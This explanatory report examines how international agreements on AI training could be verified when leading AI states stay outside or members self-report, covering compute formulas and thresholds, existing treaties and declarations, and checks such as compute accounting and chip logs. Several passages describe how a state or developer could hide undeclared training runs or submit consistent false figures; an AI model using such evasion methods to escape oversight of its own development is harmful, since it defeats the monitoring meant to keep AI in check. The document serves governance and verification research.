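# Verifying AI training agreements that leave out leading AI states or rely on self-reported data

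## What would an agreement on AI training have to check?

An international agreement on AI training sets rules between states for how developers may build the most capable AI models. The rules might require a developer to announce a large project in advance or test a model before release, and the strictest proposals would forbid some projects outright. Such rules do little good unless the parties can find out what the others are doing. This is often difficult because the states that do most of the training may never join, and those that do join may have to share only figures they compile themselves. Agreements in other fields have faced both problems. The Mekong River Commission has worked for three decades without China, the country upstream, as a member, and many environmental treaties rely on national reports. Few existing AI agreements cover training, so proposals and analogies still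 outnumber actual cases.

### Training runs and how to count them

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, an algorithm uses enormous quantities of text and other data to adjust the parameters step by step so that the network's predictions improve. The text is split into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, counts AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and notes that frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

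Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

Governments worry about what a model can do, but a treaty would count the operations used to train it, because scientists cannot yet infer a model's properties from its parameters reliably enough to prove anything to a foreign government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges this limit. Hardware is easier to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas AI chips are physical objects that come from a handful of manufacturers, sit in large buildings and use a lot of power.

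There are two common ways to estimate training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both. One starts from the model. For a large dense transformer, a design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter costs about two of them per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Many newer models switch on only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those P has to be the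 active number.

The other estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, U the utilisation (the share of peak speed reached in practice) and L the duration in seconds. For example, a cluster might have 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit for AI hardware. Each has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the cluster performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds and therefore uses roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first formula gives the same total for a dense model with a trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens.

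Neither formula gives an exact figure, and the Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30%. The total also depends on which compute is included. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for failed experiments does not count, nor does compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from (distillation). Two honest developers using different definitions would declare different totals for the same work, so states would have to agree on one definition before an inspector could call a figure wrong.

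### Thresholds, and how quickly a run crosses them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to notify or a ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as simple decision rules. Its two prominent examples are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some draft treaties set their own thresholds.

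At 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, the cluster in the example passes 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days. A yearly report would therefore describe models that already exist, and an inspector who visits every quarter could arrive after the run has ended. Late discovery may be tolerable under a duty to notify, since the developer can still hand over the missing information. It is not tolerable under a ban, because the finished model is a file that can be moved elsewhere.

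States have two ways around this. They can require notice before a run begins, or they can apply the rule to clusters instead of runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version of the first, in which the developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company that supplies the computing power confirms the notification before it grants access to the chips. For the second, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that drafters can set a threshold in FLOP/s as well as in FLOP. Executive Order 14110 did both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts that the order also covered hosts of clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal networking. The 100,000 H100s above run at about that speed. A large data centre takes many months to build, so a rule about clusters gives inspectors more time than a rule about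 runs. However, inspectors cannot tell from a cluster's size alone what its owner does with it, and most of what AI chips do in a given week may be ordinary service to customers.

Compute also has a weakness as a measure that inspection cannot fix. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If the compute needed halved every year, to take a hypothetical rate, a capability that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take slightly less than 10²⁵ five years later, which is below even the European threshold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives a suggestive example. The model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which the report attributes to pruning and better selection of data. The comparison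 covers only some benchmarks, and parameters are only one factor in training compute, but it clearly points towards needing less compute for the same capability.

The obvious remedy is to revise the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for the means to pause AI development, proposes that a panel of experts do so regularly, using tests of dangerous capabilities to calibrate it. Each reduction makes checking harder, however. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Given the same trend, Baker and colleagues think that probably no regime could hold back a given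 capability for ever, and that verification would monitor the newest models while governments prepare defences. That seems the right aim for any agreement based on compute, whoever its members are.

### Where frontier training takes place

Most AI training takes place in the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware through public records, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the United States has 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 and China has about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. These estimates, from October 2026, rest largely on customs records. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known computing clusters found about three-quarters of the performance in the United States and 15% in China. The methods differ, so the two Chinese figures do not show that China's share fell.

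Ownership is just as lopsided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All of these numbers include chips that run finished models for customers, so they measure the capacity to train rather than actual training. An August 2026 chart by the commentator Poleg comes closer to measuring training by adding up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database. Nearly all of it belongs to models from the United States or China. However, the chart assigns each model to its developers' country, regardless of where the chips were located.

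China's share is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute. The capacity of individual sites is somewhat easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents.

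The second formula shows that the gap matters less for a treaty than one might expect. If a single run could use the whole Horinger site at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half days, compared with about six hours at Colossus 2. China is far behind in total capacity, but one site of Horinger's size could easily break a rule set at 10²⁵, and in ninety days it could also pass 10²⁶ with room to spare. The time available for a check is also shrinking, because Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

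### Absent states and unchecked data

How much AI compute an agreement covers depends heavily on which states stay out. By Epoch's figures, an agreement that included every country except the United States and China would cover about 18% of the AI compute installed since 2022. If only China stayed out, it would cover about 90%. Here, an outside state is one that has not joined the agreement and has no obligation to provide data or access under it.

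Membership determines which states must provide information, not whether that information is true. A state could join, file a declaration every year and never admit an inspector, leaving its partners with only its word for what happens in its data centres. Leaving out leading AI states and relying on self-reported data are independent gaps, so an agreement can have either, both or neither.

| | Members' data checked | Members' data unchecked |
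|---|---|---|
| Leading AI states are members | Parties can confirm most frontier training; the main doubt is hidden sites | Parties have figures for most frontier training but must take them on trust |
| Leading AI states are outside | Parties can confirm a small share of frontier training; for the rest they rely on evidence from a distance | Parties have unconfirmed figures for a small share and evidence from a distance for the rest |

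The two gaps call for different remedies. If the problem is a member's data, the other members at least have a declaration to test, and they can press for access because that member's government has accepted obligations. A state outside the agreement has accepted none, so its neighbours learn about it through remote monitoring, which means gathering evidence without its consent, for example from satellites, trade records or intelligence. More inspections among the members do not help them monitor an outside state.

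Developers can also rent chips in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions as a weakness of controls based on location. A company from a non-member state might train its model in a member's data centre, where the member could require the cloud provider to report the run. A member's own company might train abroad to avoid reporting. An agreement therefore has to specify whether its rules depend on where the chips are or where the developer is based. Rules that depend only on the developer would miss foreign customers using data centres in member states.

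### What it means to check a declaration

A declaration is a statement by a state or company about its own chips, data centres or training runs. Monitoring means collecting evidence, for example from a power meter inside a data centre or a satellite photograph of its cooling equipment. Verification compares a declaration, or the absence of one, with evidence that the state or company does not control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification more loosely, as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, which leaves open where the evidence comes from. The source is crucial for unchecked data, because a company's usage logs may be detailed and still prove little if the company alone could have written or altered them.

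Baker and colleagues want inspectors to establish that declarations are both correct and complete. Suppose the owner of the 100,000 H100s declares a single run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over ninety days, below a threshold of 10²⁶. If the run actually used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the declaration is incorrect. If the figure is accurate but the owner also carried out a second large run on the same chips and did not mention it, the declaration is correct but incomplete. An inspector might suspect a second run from compute accounting, which compares the work the chips are said to have done with the work they could have done in the same period. The cluster could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the declared run accounts for only about a quarter of them. The rest might be a secret run, or it might be idle time and ordinary customer traffic. If the second run took place in a building that the owner never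 declared, compute accounting for the first cluster would not detect it.

A party that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these routes carries the least risk of discovery. Baker and colleagues infer that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, so perfect checks on declared runs are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared clusters. They add that a cheat could combine several violations, each too small for inspectors to notice, and therefore suggest a safety margin in the thresholds. Even correct and complete declarations need careful reading, because a developer may honestly report a run that breaks the rules and hope that no one notices.

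The literature disagrees somewhat about how much of this is possible today. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but the claim has held up better for measurement and reporting than for verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that none of the existing threshold rules had an independent technical means of confirming that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably still get around the technical methods, whether built into chips or attached to them, until much more research is done; whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but their reliability is unclear. The UN Scientific Advisory Board insists that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight, but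 names it as one of the places to start while the more sophisticated on-chip methods are developed, which it expects to take several years.

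## Which AI agreements exist, who is outside them and what must members report?

No published international agreement in force in December 2026 limits how much compute a developer may use for training or gives one state the right to inspect training in another. The United States and China have not signed any AI treaty in common. Most existing agreements are either treaties that hardly any states have ratified or promises without legal force. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires American and Chinese companies to report their largest models if they want to offer them in the EU. However, the Act is EU law, and the countries where those companies train have made no commitments under it.

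| Instrument | Legal force | Leading AI states absent | Data owed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (2026) | Treaty; China was the first founding member to ratify | United States | None in the official summary | No checking body in the official summary |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Treaty, not yet in force | China; the United States has signed but not ratified | Periodic reports on how each party applies the convention | The parties, in a joint conference |
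| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Set up by resolution; creates no duties for states | None, though the United States opposed the panel | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Non-binding | None | None | Nobody |
| Declaration on military AI (2026) | Non-binding | United States and China | Some information on national oversight, where security allows | Nobody |
| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Cooperation between institutes, no treaty | China | None | Members test some models together |
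| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Political understanding | None | Alerts about serious incidents, not yet defined | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | None; companies from both countries signed | A published safety framework | Nobody |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework (2025) | Voluntary | China | Published answers to a questionnaire | Nobody outside the company |
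| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (2024) | Binding EU law, in force | Both, as states; their companies must comply to sell in the EU | Notice of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and documentation on request | European Commission |

### One treaty around China, another around Europe

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. It does not include the United States, Japan, South Korea or any EU member. Three of the absent countries, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, matter most to the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed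 at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then there were 38 founding members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to approve the agreement.

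The official summary of the agreement, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and "global governance" on AI, and mentions no duty to report anything. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Both summaries are short and could have left out a reporting clause, but it would be strange for both to omit a duty to declare training runs, which would be the most intrusive provision in any AI treaty so far.

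The organisation's purpose also makes such a duty unlikely. Analysts cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, and China has emphasised practical partnerships and training for officials and engineers in poorer countries. Members that join to gain access to AI have little reason to demand figures from the country providing it. If members did agree to share data on AI training, the agreement would cover China's AI compute but not the much larger American share.

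The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, "including all G7 members", and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Three of the G7 members, France, Germany and Italy, do not appear on the party list in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, but the EU's signature covers them. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

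The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must ratify before a waiting period of at least three months begins. Even if all four had ratified in early December 2026, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027.

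Ratification would do little to help verify training in any case. Article 24 requires each party to report on what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. These reports cover national policy, such as remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Article 3 largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which includes most training. It also does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

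Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies, which carry out nearly all frontier training. These choices differ, according to the party declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, whereas Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU intends to meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act, so the convention would not change the compute figures that a company in the EU must report.

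Of the 37 WAICO signatories named in these lists, only Georgia has also signed the European convention. Neither treaty regulates training, but the leading AI states are split between them. Anyone who wanted to add compute reporting to either treaty would have to start with one leading AI state missing.

### Declarations and expert bodies

The two leading AI states, the United States and China, were among more than 80 countries that endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration covers wider access to AI, economic growth and trustworthy systems, and relies on voluntary initiatives. It sets no limit on training and no duty to supply data. A year earlier, China signed the corresponding statement in Paris, but the United States refused.

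The military declaration of the same month was more specific and attracted fewer countries. Of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 signed it, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not the United States or China. The text is non-binding and sets out 20 principles for the use of AI in war, such as human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command. One principle encourages states to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". Each government decides what that condition allows, and the information would cover how armies supervise AI, not how anyone trains it.

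Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a milder text at the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Other delegates blamed tensions between the United States and its European allies, so the added detail may not be the only reason the number fell from 60 to 35. The drop is still a discouraging sign for training rules, because a duty to declare compute would be far more concrete than any of the 20 principles.

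The United States and China, the two leading AI states, both take part in UN talks on AI. The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). When governments met for a UN dialogue in July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good. The panel can assess published research, but states and companies are not obliged to give it unpublished figures.

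The network of government institutes that test AI models comes closer to practical verification. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as its first members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The members run joint tests to check whether their methods give the same results, for example when a model works in different languages or carries out tasks as an agent.

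Some institutes also test foreign models before release. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two American models before their release, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, because the companies agreed to it. The tests measured what the models could do, which reveals little about the number of operations used to train them. An inspector would need data centre records to confirm a compute figure, and membership of the network does not provide them.

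### What the United States and China have agreed

An understanding between the United States and China would matter more for training than all the multilateral texts combined, because the two countries host most of the world's AI compute. Their governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, as reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side presented its views on the risks and its own measures, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the dialogue nor the affirmation involved data about training.

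President Trump and Xi went somewhat further in Washington in September 2026. They agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and established a regular dialogue. Its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American documents use "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI as a whole, so the term does not limit the dialogue to future systems that outperform humans.

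The channel is the closest the two governments have come to a duty to share information. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. An alert would also arrive only after something had gone wrong. If a developer lost control of a model during training and its government used the channel, the other government would learn about that run but not about the runs that went smoothly.

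Straight after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In a speech on 10 November, however, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange would teach each government how the other tests models, but it might still not know which models the other had tested or what they scored.

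The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent was more definite on American television, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). However, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement also concerns how armed forces use AI, and another government could not easily confirm compliance from outside, because software may look the same whether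 or not an officer approves its decisions.

These accounts contain no limit on training, no definition of a reportable incident and no arrangement for inspections. Analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year. According to the same article, the Chinese statement left out chip controls, among other subjects. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

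The only measure that week that bore directly on training was an American restriction, not an agreement. Three days before the meeting, Global Times reports, American officials tightened limits on who may use some advanced chips remotely, and the Chinese government objected. American export controls already limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, and rules on remote access can stop them from renting the same chips in another country. Together, these rules may constrain Chinese training more than any text in the table does. But the United States imposes them on China, which owes it no information under them. They also give China no assurance about American training, which a mutual agreement would have to provide.

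### What companies report voluntarily

Companies have made some promises where governments have not agreed to report on training. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level.

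The Seoul signatories made an unusually strong promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. "Develop" includes training, so on paper companies from both leading states have accepted a limit on training. In practice, each company sets its own thresholds, usually in terms of dangerous capabilities instead of FLOP, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company can also rewrite its framework. The commitments mention sharing more detailed information with trusted parties such as a company's home government, but no foreign government can demand it.

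Reporting under the Hiroshima Process is more regular. The G7 began the process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for companies to explain how they follow the code. Around 20 organisations submitted the first reports that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. No Chinese company was among them.

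The OECD publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions on matters such as risk assessment, information security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Readers can compare how two companies describe their testing, and if a whistleblower later contradicts a false answer, that answer is on record. But the questions are about risk management, and a company can answer them without disclosing the compute used in any training run. Nobody outside the company audits the answers. This reporting framework would be a convenient place to collect compute figures, since the forms, the publisher and the habit of reporting already exist, but companies could leave a new question blank.

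### Compute reporting required by law

The United States briefly required AI developers and cluster owners to report compute data. Under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, a company that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the trained model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports that also covered projects planned for the next six months. The rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

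A second draft rule under the same order is more relevant to states outside an agreement. It would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their chips to train large, potentially dangerous models. The United States would have received data on foreign developers without asking any foreign government, because American companies controlled the servers. This rule also remained a draft. Even at their height, the American requirements sent reports only to the American government, and other states had no right to see them.

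That leaves the duty in the AI Act as the most important requirement to report training compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (potential harm on the scale of the whole EU market) once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or of knowing that it will reach it. Without the second condition, the owner of the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days, wait the full two weeks, and use nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before notifying the Commission.

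The Commission's guidelines therefore expect companies to estimate the total before the main training run starts, with a 30% margin of error. The estimate must include the main run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP knows long beforehand that it will use thirty times the threshold, so an honest company should notify the Commission while the model is still in training. A run planned at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to classify, because an error within the permitted 30% could mean that the true total exceeds the threshold.

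Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cutoff is 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company could add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, nine times the threshold for a new model, without having to notify the Commission. The rule spares small firms that fine-tune an open model, but it also leaves some very large computations unreported, and the amount that can go unreported increases with the original model's training compute.

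Besides notifying the Commission, companies must keep technical documentation of the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can request these documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself through a programming interface or by asking for the source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules by restricting a model, withdrawing it from the EU market, or fining the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP are legal, but their developers have additional duties. Companies calculate the figures in the documentation themselves, so how far the Commission can trust them depends on what other evidence it can obtain.

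These powers extend beyond the EU because the Act applies to companies that offer models there, wherever the companies and their chips are located. An American company that trains in Texas and a Chinese company that trains in Inner Mongolia must both notify the Commission if they want European customers. The Act does not give the Commission the right to enter either data centre. It also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so Japan or Canada could not count on seeing the underlying figures. A foreign developer that trains a model for its own country's armed forces and never offers it in Europe does not have to notify the Commission.

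## What can self-reported compute data prove about a training run?

A self-reported compute figure proves little until the other members of an agreement have the records and access to test it. Suppose a member state declares one training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 20,000 H100s over 60 days. The run is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would not trigger special duties under a threshold like the European Union's. But at 40% utilisation, the site could have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The declared run accounts for a fifth of that capacity, and the rest would be enough for three more runs at the threshold.

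### Comparing the declared figures with each other

The other members can first check whether the numbers in the declaration are consistent with each other, which requires no access. If the member says it trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as declared. The chip figures fit that total less well. If all 20,000 chips had worked on the run for the full 60 days, they would have reached less than 8% of their peak speed, whereas Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about 50% in training. At 40%, the whole site would have finished in under 12 days. The run may have shared the chips with other jobs, or the declared total may be too low, and the other members can ask which.

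Such questions expose careless mistakes and poorly prepared lies, but not false figures that a government has chosen to be consistent. If the member had declared 4,000 chips instead of 20,000, its figures would have agreed with each other, whether or not they were true.

Records kept by an outside company are harder for a developer to alter than its own. Cloud providers already log chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use to bill their customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today. But a developer that owns its data centre has no such provider, and a provider may answer to the same government as the developer. Baker and colleagues therefore plan for possible collusion among chip designers, cloud companies and users at a government's direction. That assumption is reasonable for a treaty between rivals, though it would be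 demanding for a domestic regulator.

### Accounting for the rest of the site

Compute accounting deals with the four-fifths of capacity that the declared run leaves unexplained. The simplest version in Baker and colleagues works in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour):

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at peak speed, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ at 40% utilisation. The declared run therefore accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. The site had 28.8 million available, so the owner must explain another 23 million. If the owner can show that half of the site's chip-hours went to serving customers and a tenth were lost to maintenance, nearly 6 million would remain unexplained. At the same utilisation, that is enough for about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the declared run used.

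The share of capacity that members must account for depends on what they want to rule out. A separate secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 24% of the site's capacity, so they could rule one out even with a fairly large gap in the accounting. But the declared model is only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP short of the threshold. To rule out that the developer trained it for long enough to cross the threshold, members would have to account for about 95% of capacity. Larger sites leave less room for error because the same amount of compute is a smaller share of their capacity. For 100,000 H100s over 90 days, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is only about 3% of capacity.

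Baker and colleagues think that measurements from outside the chips suit agreements that allow a sizeable margin of error, probably in their early years, before better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous. Such measurements are already poorly suited to checking a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at a large modern site.

Utilisation is the hardest number to settle. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and programming. If inspectors assume too low a figure, an efficient operator can do extra work that doesn't show up in the accounts. They should therefore assume a high figure, but this penalises honest operators who are less efficient. If the declared run achieved 30% utilisation, it used 7.4 million chip-hours, but an inspector who assumes 40% will credit only 5.6 million. The difference looks like 2.7 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations,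 enough to suggest a breach that never happened. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, but rival states may object because this means sharing technology.

Electricity meters on each server can show how long the chips were active. The number of operations is much harder to work out from power use, because power also depends on the type of calculation and the chips' clock speed and temperature. The time of day also matters slightly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the cluster's speed varied by 1–2% over the day.

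Another method is to classify workloads by their patterns of power use and data traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training across ten model architectures when operators cooperated. Nobody had yet systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Its 2026 guide, *Summary*, suggests giving inspectors temporary access to sample jobs so that they can learn a site's normal patterns. This would probably help more with honest sites than with a state that knows which patterns the inspectors expect.

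The members could also reduce the computing capacity they need to account for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the data links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to each other and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to and from customers but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could then worry less about chips that serve customers. However, new training methods need far less communication, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far from the frontier, but they suggest that the members would need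 to revise the limit regularly.

### Logs that show signs of tampering

Compute accounting gives a dishonest owner a reason to report harmless jobs that never ran, to account for chip-hours spent on undeclared work. The members therefore need evidence that the reported jobs took place. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed an early scheme for providing this evidence, based on logs inside the chips.

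In Shavit's scheme, a chip's firmware (the low-level software built into it) occasionally records the model weights in the chip's memory. The owner can show inspectors a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change, instead of the weights themselves. The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors select chips at random, read their logs and ask for the transcript of the run that produced the weights behind each hash. If the owner cannot supply one, the chip may have been used in an undeclared run.

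A fairly small sample could be enough. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 of the 20,000 chips would produce about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, just enough to bring the declared model to the threshold. If inspectors read the logs of 59 randomly chosen chips, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000. If the owner used the whole site, the extra training would take only three days, but every chip could then hold a trace of it if the firmware made records often enough.

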